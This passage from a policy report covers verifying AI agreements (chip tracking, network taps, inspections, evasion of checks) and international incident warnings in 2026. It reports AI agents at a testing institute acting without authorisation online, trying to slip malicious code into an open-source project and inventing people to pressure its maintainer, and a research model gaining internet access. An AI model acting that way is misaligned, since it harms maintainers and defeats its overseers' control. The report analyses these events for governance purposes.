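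The United States can impose location checks and return requests as a condition of export, and a bill to require location checks passed a House committee in March 2026. These measures let the US government monitor other countries' chips without letting those countries monitor American ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead proposes an international registry in which chip factories would also report their output and inspectors would conduct surprise audits. The Network could design the reporting forms for such a registry, but it could not require chip manufacturers to complete them.

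### Hardware records of computing use

A chip's location does not show what it is being used for. The simplest solution would be to have chips record their own activity. H100s already count their calculations, but Nvidia built the counters for finding faults, and an owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If work began now, they would be in general use between about 2032 and 2034.

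Chips used to verify compliance would not need to be tamper-proof. A government laboratory can open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing that to thousands of chips would be prohibitively expensive. Ansari therefore recommends designs in which tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find later.

Governments in more of a hurry could add equipment to existing data centres. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a design for two governments that completely distrust each other:

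1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic that enters and leaves a group of servers.
2. The taps turn this traffic into hashes, short codes that no longer match if anyone changes the data. The foreign government receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
3. Later, the foreign government picks some hashes at random. The owner must put the matching data into a sealed set of computers at the site.
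4. Each side's own computer in that set repeats the recorded work, checks that it gives the same output, and looks for breaches, such as the use of an unapproved model.
5. The foreign government learns the verdict but does not see the data.

The owner cannot later falsify the history to hide violations, because the hashes would not match. Cankaya also points out that a government cheating in secret has to evade every random check, since being caught once is enough to expose it.

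Repeating a computation to check it helps only if it gives the same answer each time, and AI models often give slightly different ones. A cheater could blame any mismatch on this noise. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) largely removes that excuse for models in use, but not in training. In its experiments, a checker who knew certain details of how the owner had run a model could predict the model's outputs exactly on four types of Nvidia chip.

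Mismatches would still happen by accident, for example when a stray particle flips a bit in memory. The agreement would soon collapse if governments treated each one as cheating, but if they excused every mismatch, they could cheat without consequences. Cankaya wants governments to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, but doesn't specify a procedure.

A hidden program could also run inside a server without sending any data past a network tap. One remedy is to make the owner fill the server's whole memory with prescribed numbers, leaving no room for a secret model, and read back a random sample. *Memory Wipes*, a paper by the British hardware engineering firm Amodo, estimates from early tests that this would take about 43 minutes for one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system. Including the disks would raise the time to about 24 hours, too long for frequent checks.

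Most of this equipment exists only as designs or small pilots. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that the firm is building a pilot on a single rack of chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the methods and publishes both failures and successes. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop whose participants were still deciding how to build small demonstrations of network taps.

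Experts disagree somewhat about how quickly this could improve. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Both could be right, since governments have not yet made a serious effort.

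All of this equipment would require physical access. Foreign specialists would have to check how it was wired, and Cankaya assumes that cameras, sensors or guards would watch it continuously. Institutes that cannot make a company hand over a model for two weeks are unlikely to get permission to leave monitoring equipment in its data centre for years.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a more detailed design for the taps, would not find a secret data centre either. It could only check declared work and account for the use of known sites.

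### On-site inspection

Inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers against a registry and see whether the machines are running, but they need the kind of records described above to tell whether a rack is training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather.

Inspections are the most mature way to check a data centre. Wasil and colleagues thought they needed some more research but no technical breakthrough, and Ansari rates them as usable now. They take a lot of work, so Avellar and Grunewald would save them for risky cases and use easier methods, such as live video, elsewhere. Inspectors on a video call would have to give unexpected instructions, because AI can now generate a convincing tour of a data centre.

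Inspectors can be fooled in person too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. They allege that the group set up non-working copies, with manufacturers' labels and serial numbers, in place of servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of the people they meet and test whether the equipment works.

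In a hypothetical data centre with 1,000 server racks, the operator is secretly using 50 to train a forbidden model. Inspectors choose 50 racks at random and can always recognise misuse. The chance that the first rack is not being misused is 950/1,000, the chance for the second is then 949/999, and so on. Multiplying all 50 fractions gives a chance of about 0.07 that the inspectors find no misuse, so they have about a 93% chance of finding at least one misused rack.

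| Situation, with 50 racks checked | Chance of finding misuse |
|---|---|
| 50 misused racks, and inspectors may open any rack | 93% |
| The same, but inspectors recognise misuse only half the time | 72% |
| 10 misused racks, and inspectors may open any rack | 40% |
| 50 misused racks, and the operator may refuse access to 20 racks | 80% |
| 50 misused racks, and the operator may refuse access to 100 racks | 0% |
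| 50 misused racks in a second building that nobody declared | 0% |

Sampling works well when inspectors can go anywhere. Even if only 10 racks were misused, monthly visits would bring the chance of discovery within a year above 99%, provided the misuse continued and the inspectors chose new racks each time. Discovering violations quickly makes an agreement easier to keep.

If the operator has a right to keep inspectors away from 100 racks, it will put all the misuse there, and the inspectors will find nothing even if they open the other 900. If only 20 racks are protected, at least 30 misused racks remain exposed, and the inspectors still have an 80% chance of finding misuse. Governments could therefore let companies protect a few racks for commercial secrets, as long as those racks were too few to hide any cheating that mattered.

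The institutes are currently much closer to the 100-rack case, since a developer can refuse to show them anything. They can also infer very little from a refusal, because the developer may just be protecting its secrets.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Training an advanced model takes many people, and any of them might report a breach. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the simplest methods, because they need no new technology and could expose even a hidden data centre. The programmes' success would depend on how many people knew about the cheating and how loyal those people were. Interviews with staff have the same weakness, since some people lie well.

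*Radical Optionality* recommends legal protection for employees at AI companies who report dangers to their government. That would help if the company were cheating, but not if the government were cheating too, because it would be unlikely to protect the people who reported it. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison after Israeli agents abducted him in Rome. Israel has never joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, so his evidence gave international inspectors no right to enter the site.

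Iran was already a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when an exiled opposition group announced in August 2002 that the country was building secret nuclear sites, including an enrichment plant at Natanz. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency visited the plant in February 2003, and years of inspections followed. Verification needs both informants who can point out hidden sites and inspectors who are able to visit them.

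Governments can also use their intelligence agencies, which do not need the other side's permission. Satellite and infrared images can reveal large buildings that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. But a cryptocurrency mine or a weather centre could look much the same as an AI data centre, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Spies and intercepted messages may give better evidence, but a government can rarely publish it without exposing the source.

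Other countries then have to decide whether to believe the accusation. Many will remember the confident American claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war, which turned out to be false. The Network would also have trouble passing on intelligence, because most of its members are outside the Five Eyes alliance.

### Inspection rights in nuclear and chemical treaties

Under the non-proliferation treaty, states without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Inspectors count and sample the material, attach seals and install cameras. Iraq passed these checks in the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the inspectors were visiting. The agency had concentrated on declared material and facilities, and most proposals for verifying AI agreements are limited in the same way.

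After that failure the IAEA began using a much wider range of information about each country, and in 1997 it produced an Additional Protocol to its agreements. The protocol lets inspectors go anywhere on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and take samples that reveal tiny traces of nuclear material. The protocol is voluntary. About 140 states have brought it into force, but Iran has not ratified it.

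The IAEA can also ask for a special inspection if a state's explanations are not good enough. In 1993 it asked to see two sites in North Korea, which refused and soon announced that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors never saw the sites, but the refusal was a breach, and the agency's board reported it to the UN Security Council. Baker and colleagues suggest that refusing an inspection should also count as a breach in AI agreements. The operator with 100 closed racks would then have to open them or be in breach.

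The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strongest right of entry. Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused government cannot refuse, and the convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The host can cover sensitive equipment or limit which rooms inspectors enter, but it must then try to prove its compliance another way.

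No government requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 27 years, even after UN and chemical weapons experts held Syria's government responsible for a sarin attack in 2017. Governments may fear that an inspection would find nothing, or that the accused country would demand one in return. Strong inspection rights in an AI treaty could likewise go unused if governments did not want a confrontation.

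The timetable for chemical weapons inspections would also be far too slow for AI. After inspectors arrive in the country, the host can wait up to 108 hours before letting them into the site. Chemicals and nuclear material often leave traces that last for years, but an operator could delete a model in minutes. A surprise visit would therefore be of little use without records that the operator could not alter.

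China and the United States, the states that matter most for AI, are two of the five countries that the non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear powers, so they accept IAEA inspections only at civilian sites they have chosen to offer. An AI treaty would have to place stricter inspection duties on them than the nuclear treaty does.

### What the Network could contribute

The Network's members could test verification methods long before governments agreed to use them, as seismologists did for nuclear tests. Baker and colleagues suggest that safety institutes help pay for research and take part in pilot projects. Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the British institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined inspected code together and then ran it on private data that none of them wanted to reveal to the others. A government could use the same approach to test a secret model without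 seeing it.

Members could also try to defeat each other's verification methods. A developer or chip company has little reason to publish a weakness in its own product, but a foreign institute would gain some credit for finding one. The institutes would have to share the details carefully, because they could also help someone evade inspection.

Inspectors take years to train, and no country has many people who understand both AI chips and adversarial inspection. The institutes could practise on computers that their own governments control, such as Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which contains more than 5,000 Nvidia chips. A joint team from Japan, Kenya and France could try to find a group of racks that the British had deliberately misused. The exercise would need only an invitation, and it would show how often inspectors miss what they are looking for.

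Aarne argues in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that governments cannot make agreements about this technology without precise standards for it. The Network is well placed to draft these standards, and numerical thresholds are the most urgent part. The IAEA plans its inspections around 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for one bomb. AI has no equivalent figure, and Cankaya asks how much secret computing would be enough to matter.

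A rough calculation shows why the power limit for registering data centres is hard to set. Scher and Thiergart discuss registering those that use more than a megawatt of electricity, enough for about 1,000 H100s. At a realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second each, 1,000 of these chips would take about ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. Ten unregistered sites just below the power limit could reach it in about a month if they worked together efficiently, and methods for training models over ordinary internet connections are improving.

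Any figure would also go out of date. Ansari notes that the computing power used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months, while developers need less of it each year to reach a given level of ability. Changing a number in a treaty's main text might require a new round of ratification. The Network could instead review the figure every year, and a treaty could refer to the latest version.

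The Network's main disadvantage for this work is that China is not a member. Inspectors who had practised only on allied computers would not know how Chinese data centres are built, and China would have little reason to accept methods it had no part in designing. Chinese, American and other researchers have drawn on past cooperation to examine what the two countries could verify together (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*). The Network could invite Chinese specialists to its verification trials without admitting China as a member, although the American institute might object.

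## Coordination in emergencies: the incidents of 2026

A government that learns of an AI agent breaking into hospital computers may have only hours to respond, while inspectors who find a gap in a chip registry can spend weeks investigating it. The first report of a break-in may also come from a victim in another country. Several incidents in 2026 gave governments reasons to warn each other about AI, and in September the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel.

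### What a warning system needs

Governments have the most practice coordinating emergency responses to infectious diseases. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement that covers almost every country, a government must assess a suspicious outbreak within 48 hours. It must then notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours if the outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, and it could lead to limits on travel or trade. Each country also has an office that the WHO can reach at any time, and a health ministry that can close a market or quarantine travellers.

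A warning system for AI would need similar parts: a duty to warn, a contact on duty, a shared scale of severity, and people with the authority to act. The Network's founding statement provides none of them, and its later guidance is about testing. Some members have a few of these parts domestically. The EU's AI Office can call for corrective measures, and the United States showed in June that it could cut off a model's foreign users within hours. But a warning sent through the Network would reach a testing laboratory, whose head would then have to contact a minister. It might also arrive when the laboratory was closed, since 9 a.m. on a Monday in Canberra in December is 10 p.m. on Sunday in London.

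A legal duty to reply does not guarantee a quick reply. On 30 December 2019, ProMED, an informal email network of disease specialists, carried reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. On 1 January, the WHO used its treaty right under the International Health Regulations to ask China about the outbreak. The regulations require a first reply within 24 hours, but China's came on 3 January.

The severity scale is probably the hardest part to agree on. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business site, cites a count by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, of incidents in which AI systems escaped their users' control. The centre had recorded 1,664 by August, including 306 in July, or about ten a day. If governments called each other about every incident, the people on duty would soon stop paying attention. Even if only one in a hundred warranted a call,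 there would be about three calls a month at July's rate.

Governments could borrow the method of the International Health Regulations by asking whether an AI system acted without authorisation, whether it affected computers in another country, whether it is still active, and whether others could soon be affected in the same way. They would have to issue a warning if the answer to at least two of these questions was yes. This rule is only an illustration, but the incidents of 2026 show where it would work and what it would miss.

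### An accident at a testing institute

The British institute caused one of the year's incidents itself. In July 2026, as Wählisch recounts, AI agents it was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure one of its maintainers. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and was not actively monitoring them.

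The institute's own staff discovered the behaviour, and the institute published an incident report even though Britain has no mandatory incident reporting for AI. This is some evidence against the prediction that governments keep quiet about embarrassing failures at home, but it is fairly weak because the agent had acted on a public website where outsiders might have noticed it.

A published report helps other laboratories avoid the same mistake, and Wählisch thinks Germany's new institute should learn from this one by monitoring its agents continuously and strictly limiting what they can reach. A warning, however, has to arrive while the agent is still active. The illustrative rule would probably have required one, because the agent had acted without authorisation and contributors to the project could have been in other countries.

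Wählisch mentions no role for the Network in these events. The Network could still apply the lesson, since its members plan to agree on practices for testing agents. Reaching that agreement is a coordination problem, because no institute benefits from letting its own agents escape.

### Two incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents also reached American and Australian government websites during the year. Governments most need a channel for this type of incident, because the company was in one country and some of the affected computers were in another. Under the illustrative rule, the American government would have had to tell Australia.

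Australia and the United States belong to both the Network and the Five Eyes, and their cybersecurity agencies have exchanged warnings for years. The Network added very little to these other channels. It did not give OpenAI anyone to notify in Canberra or give the Australian institute a right to see the company's records of what the agents had done. A member outside the Five Eyes, such as Kenya, would have had fewer other channels.

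The other incident stayed mostly inside OpenAI, which paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's account from November, its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models continually try to break the containment so that engineers can find weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

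No government could have stopped the model that quickly, because only the developer can act in the first minutes of such an emergency. Governments matter later, when they have to decide whether other companies face the same problem. The decision to pause was also OpenAI's, and a rival with a similar fault would have had to hear about it from OpenAI or from a government that OpenAI had told.

It is less clear that foreign governments needed to know. The model acted without authorisation, but its access was limited, and the illustrative rule would have required a warning only if the fault was likely to recur elsewhere. OpenAI would have been best placed to judge that but also had the strongest reason to deny it, a weakness the rule shares with the 1986 nuclear accident convention.

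### Weaknesses in encryption

The cryptography findings of November and December were a different sort of emergency, because nothing had gone wrong yet. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. An internal version of its Claude model had found the results, which included a faster quantum attack on certain kinds of lattice. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of specialists, concluded that the attack did not break the American encryption standards, and on 3 December NIST said it remained confident in them.

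Anthropic and OpenAI had also found weaknesses that they did not publish. They told the American government, whose officials urged organisations to move faster to newer encryption but saw no immediate and widespread threat. The news site The Record reported, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, that Britain's cybersecurity agency distinguished these discoveries, which concern cryptography already in use, from the lattice papers.

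The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

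The warnings went from two companies to their own government, and the public responses came from signals intelligence, standards and cybersecurity agencies. NIST is the parent agency of the American AI institute, but it responded as the maintainer of encryption standards. The Network has no role in any of these accounts. The institutes may have spoken privately, and secrecy would have been sensible, but the Network's documents do not provide for such conversations.

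The illustrative rule would miss this case almost completely. No AI system had acted without permission or affected a foreign computer, so the answer is yes only to the last question, whether others could soon suffer. A useful scale would therefore have to cover dangerous discoveries as well as accidents. Warning others about a discovery is itself risky, because even a vague warning shows attackers where to look.

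Computer security specialists have dealt with this problem without a treaty. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. He told a small group of software makers, who worked in secret and released their fixes together that July. The technical details leaked within about two weeks. The coordination worked because everyone involved wanted the flaw fixed and the group was small enough to keep it secret for months.

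A government's spies may want to exploit a security flaw that its cybersecurity agency wants to fix. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside a few companies or one country. If Goldwasser is right, a country left out of the warnings will be exposed as soon as somebody else finds the same flaw. A treaty requiring warnings would help such a country only if its allies complied even when secrecy suited them better.

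### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The year's most important agreement on AI incidents was between the United States, a member of the Network, and China, its largest absentee. It followed a near miss involving the American military's use of AI. According to a CNN report of 18 September, based on four sources and relayed by Huxiu, an American special operations analyst used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and troops assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and realised that it was baseless. The Pentagon would not comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

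Two days after CNN's report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held eight hours of talks in New York. OpenAI coincidentally began its pause the same day. China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent had focused on creating an incident channel. Huxiu infers from the dates that the ship incident led to the channel, but neither government has connected the two.

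The plan was still loose when Trump and Xi met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary from the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, noted on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese account the next day in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

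The two texts match closely but not completely. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them side by side. The American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese text to "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the American term. The difference is harmless as long as both sides mean the same technology, but it could cause trouble if one of them later argued that an accident with an ordinary chatbot did not involve super intelligence.

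Neither statement specified which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to tell the other. Huxiu adds that China had not clearly named an office to run its side of the arrangement. The two governments had also not agreed on who would judge whether an incident was a serious threat to national security. China wanted the rules to be reciprocal, so that the United States could not set the threshold alone.

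The ship incident also shows how much a channel like this could miss. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. But the Americans did not know they had such an incident until the last moment, because the false report looked like ordinary intelligence. A Chinese officer who saw aircraft approaching the ship would have needed to call the American military. The memorandum on military crisis communications that the two sides agreed to sign, reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), would probably be more useful in such a case.

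A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China declined Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak to its defence minister. The refusal illustrates Kelly and colleagues' argument that the two countries need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis.

The agreement's one real advantage over the Network is the seniority of the people running it. Bessent and He can each reach their president. They have also kept the subject separate from the rest of the rivalry. Huxiu notes that China took part in the talks even though American agencies had accused six Chinese companies on 8 September of copying American models through their outputs. The American trade representative had kept limits on chip exports off the agenda.

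### What the November meeting settled

Bessent set out the plan for the next exchange on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, and the direct channel was meant to carry alerts about serious incidents. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

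The Network's main job is to share best practices for testing. If the American institute supplied the expertise for the dialogue, it could share the Network's guidance with China, and China could suggest changes. The other nine members would not take part, and they would learn of a Chinese warning only if Washington told them.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In an interview the next day, Bessent counted their pledge to keep humans in charge of military AI among the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's report of the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. The pledge extends Xi's November 2024 agreement with President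 Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Other reports add little detail. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to basic limits for AI safety, and that Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without defining it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposes global regulation of AI and that Xi called for the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together.

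The leaders therefore discussed AI in November, but none of these accounts describes a separate session of the dialogue that the officials had planned. The accounts also report no threshold, contact or procedure for the channel. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The table compares the Network and the new channel, as of early December 2026, with the arrangements for disease outbreaks.

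| Requirement | Disease outbreaks | The Network | American-Chinese channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to warn | Within 24 hours of assessment | None | An agreement to have a channel, with no published rule on using it |
| Contact on duty | An office in each country, at all hours | None announced | Not announced |
| Scale of severity | Two yeses out of four questions | None | "Serious" incidents, not defined |
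| Authority to act | Health ministries | Strong in the EU, weak in most institutes | Senior ministers who answer directly to the presidents |

The ministers who use the channel could act quickly in a serious incident but have not defined one. The Network's institutes have the expertise to write that definition, though they can do little about an incident themselves. A common definition would be easy for the Network to write, because members would gain from using the same one. Thurnherr's framework for the British and American institutes already treats definitions of an AI incident as safe to share with every member.

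### Who must report an incident

A government can't warn other governments about an incident until a company reports it. On 9 October, eight days after OpenAI ended its pause, Trump's new AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents. Until then, the American government had depended mainly on voluntary agreements with developers.

The rule's reach will depend on how officials read "security incident". The term clearly covers a stolen model. It is less clear whether it covers a research model that gets onto the internet without harming anyone, or one that deceives its testers inside a sealed laboratory. The reports also go to American authorities, so other countries benefit only if those authorities share them. The dispute over British access to models had already shown that the White House wanted American agencies to get access first.

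The EU already had a broader reporting duty under its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A voluntary code of practice for complying with the act sets deadlines for the first report. A developer has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

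Most of these deadlines suit a regulator that wants to learn from accidents, but they are too slow for an emergency in which agents spread between countries in an afternoon.

Companies will be less candid if they expect foreign officials to read their reports. The AI Act lets the European Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement. The Network's members could make a similar arrangement without a treaty. But most of the institutes are not regulators, so many countries would have to involve another agency, and each participant would need the power to protect the reports from its own country's courts and legislature.

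### Rehearsals

Written procedures usually fail in small ways on first use, but few organisations have published the results of rehearsals for AI emergencies. The best-documented official rehearsals came from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In June 2024 it gathered more than 50 specialists from government and industry at a Microsoft office in Virginia to work through a simulated attack on an AI system. A second exercise, in San Francisco that September, simulated an incident in financial services with about 150 participants, including some from foreign governments.

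CISA used the two exercises to write its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. The playbook lists what a company should tell the agency about an attack, such as which model it affected and how the attackers got in, and explains how the agency would pass the information on. Sharing is voluntary. CISA published much less about what had gone wrong in the exercises, so other governments can copy the procedure but learn little from the mistakes. The scenarios also had human attackers, and an AI agent acting without instructions would raise different questions, beginning with who is responsible for it.

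Researchers have simulated longer crises in a game called Intelligence Rising. Players run governments and leading AI companies over several simulated years, choosing research and policies, while facilitators decide the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, a 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last, and unexpected crises could change the course of the game. These findings are facilitators' observations of volunteers with nothing real to lose, so they are more useful as a source of scenarios than as a forecast of how ministers would behave.

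The Network's three joint exercises all tested models, and none rehearsed a warning. An unannounced drill would require little from its members. One institute could send the others an invented alert on a Saturday night, for example that an agent had copied itself to computers in three countries. The organisers would measure how long it took someone in each capital with the authority to order action to read the alert and reply. They would also check whether the recipients had understood it, because a technical summary that makes sense to an engineer may mean nothing to a duty officer at an interior ministry.

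A second round could test judgement by giving each institute the same ten invented incidents and asking which ones it would report to the others. If they disagreed on half of them, they would know they needed to agree on a common scale before setting up a telephone line. The United States and China could use the same cases to agree on the threshold for their own channel, without either having to admit to a real accident.

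## Substitute, first step or obstacle: the arguments and the treaties proposed

A threshold for warnings, a right to test models and a power to stop them would all require firmer commitments than the Network's members have made. Some analysts think firm commitments are a poor fit for AI and prefer many loosely organized groups. Others want to build up the Network gradually. A growing number of campaigners and political leaders want to skip that stage and put binding limits on the technology itself.

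### Many groups instead of one body

In the Brookings Institution commentary *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue that efforts to consolidate AI governance are "premature and ill-suited" to the technology. They were responding to calls from Sam Altman, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and others for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They prefer a "network of networks", in which safety institutes work alongside the G7, the OECD, standards bodies and the UN.

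Kerry and colleagues base their argument mainly on the speed of AI development and the limits of anyone's knowledge of it. Even developers did not expect language models to become so good at writing code, and no single government or organisation has enough expertise to follow the whole field. If several groups work on a problem, one can stall while the others carry on, and governments can compare the results. Countries also cooperate most deeply with those they already trust, so Kerry and colleagues would start with a core group of countries and add others later.

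Kerry and colleagues take the internet as their example, since it has no central government. A loose set of organisations agrees on its technical rules, and ICANN, the nonprofit that manages domain names, outgrew its original supervision by the American government. But network operators all want their networks to connect, so this is a coordination problem and offers little evidence that a similar arrangement could secure restraint. Kerry and colleagues also acknowledge that the internet spread harmful information and that engineers had to add security afterwards, which is a poor plan for an AI model that can break into hospitals.

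Redundant testing helps only when the institutes do not depend on the same source. Suppose each institute has an even chance of finding a dangerous ability in a new model. Ten institutes testing it separately would all miss the ability about once in a thousand times. If only one of them could get the model and the other nine relied on its result, they would miss it half the time. The Network is much closer to the second case, because most members have no early access and a few American companies make most of the models that matter.

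The Brookings argument is compatible with some treaties. Kerry and colleagues consider a binding European convention useful. They also think that limits on military AI must start with China and the United States, because no wider consensus is possible without them. They object to a single central institution, which a narrow treaty between two governments would not create.

### Plans for a firmer Network

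Several think tanks published plans for the Network shortly before its first meeting in November 2024. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) described the Network as more a group of separate bodies than a single organization, and proposed tiers of membership.

| Tier | Who would belong | Rights |
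|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute | Vote, lead working groups, see everything that members share |
| Associate | Countries new to the subject, or ones that core members hesitate to work with closely | Join working groups, see some material, no vote |
| Observer | Companies, universities, international organisations, other governments | Join particular projects |

A small secretariat would have permanent seats for the most developed institutes, probably the American and British ones, and one to three rotating seats. A joint fund would pay for it and help poorer members take part. Adan and colleagues also suggested secure channels for sharing technical details, like those financial intelligence units use to exchange information.

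*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, recommended meeting about every six months and finishing a few projects before starting others. It also recommended giving more say to members who contribute more, which CSIS expected would put the American and British institutes in charge. Votes in proportion to spending would have favoured Britain, whose budget CSIS put at about $65 million a year, compared with around $10 million for most members. American influence comes from American AI companies, which do not appear in the US institute's budget. Washington would be unlikely to accept being outvoted on practices that mostly affect American firms.

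*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that draws on a report by the think tank The Future Society, compared three kinds of secretariat. A rotating secretariat shares influence but loses institutional knowledge with each handover. One based in a single country is stable but invites suspicion of bias. An international organisation such as the OECD could offer legitimacy, regular funding and legal immunity, though it would move more slowly and might make companies less willing to hand over models.

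The same article proposed mutual recognition, under which a model tested by one institute would gain credibility with all of them. This would save developers time but encourage them to choose the most lenient institute. In the Network's pilot, reading scores for the same model differed by more than nine points, so members would first need a common method and pass mark. They would also need to see each other's results, but the American centre stopped publishing its evaluations of advanced models in June 2026.

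Two years later, the members have adopted the easier parts of these plans. They meet, Britain coordinates their work, and they have agreed on guidance for evaluators. They have not announced a tiered membership, a staffed secretariat or a joint fund. Money was probably not the main obstacle, since a secretariat of ten people would cost a small fraction of what Britain spends on its institute each year.

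None of these changes would have given an institute a right of access to a model. Even with a full secretariat, the White House could still have asked developers in September to keep their models from Britain. *Safer together* came closest to anticipating this problem, warning that institutes might rely too much on one another and then lose a partner to a political shift.

### Bans and binding limits

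Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Time that governments should ban superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). Campaigners generally use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, made its demands in the same week. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, wrote as its president that every country should:

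- license AI companies before they develop a model and again before they release it
- make companies liable for harm, and executives criminally liable for serious harm
- halt the most dangerous work, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems
- exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements

Most of this list does not need a treaty. The EU could license models and shut companies out of its market on its own, and losing that market would cost a developer a great deal. A licensing authority would need people who can test models, so the policy would probably expand the institutes and give them the legal powers they lack. The halt would be harder without a treaty, because a country that stopped alone would give its rivals the lead, and testing finished products would not reveal forbidden work inside a company.

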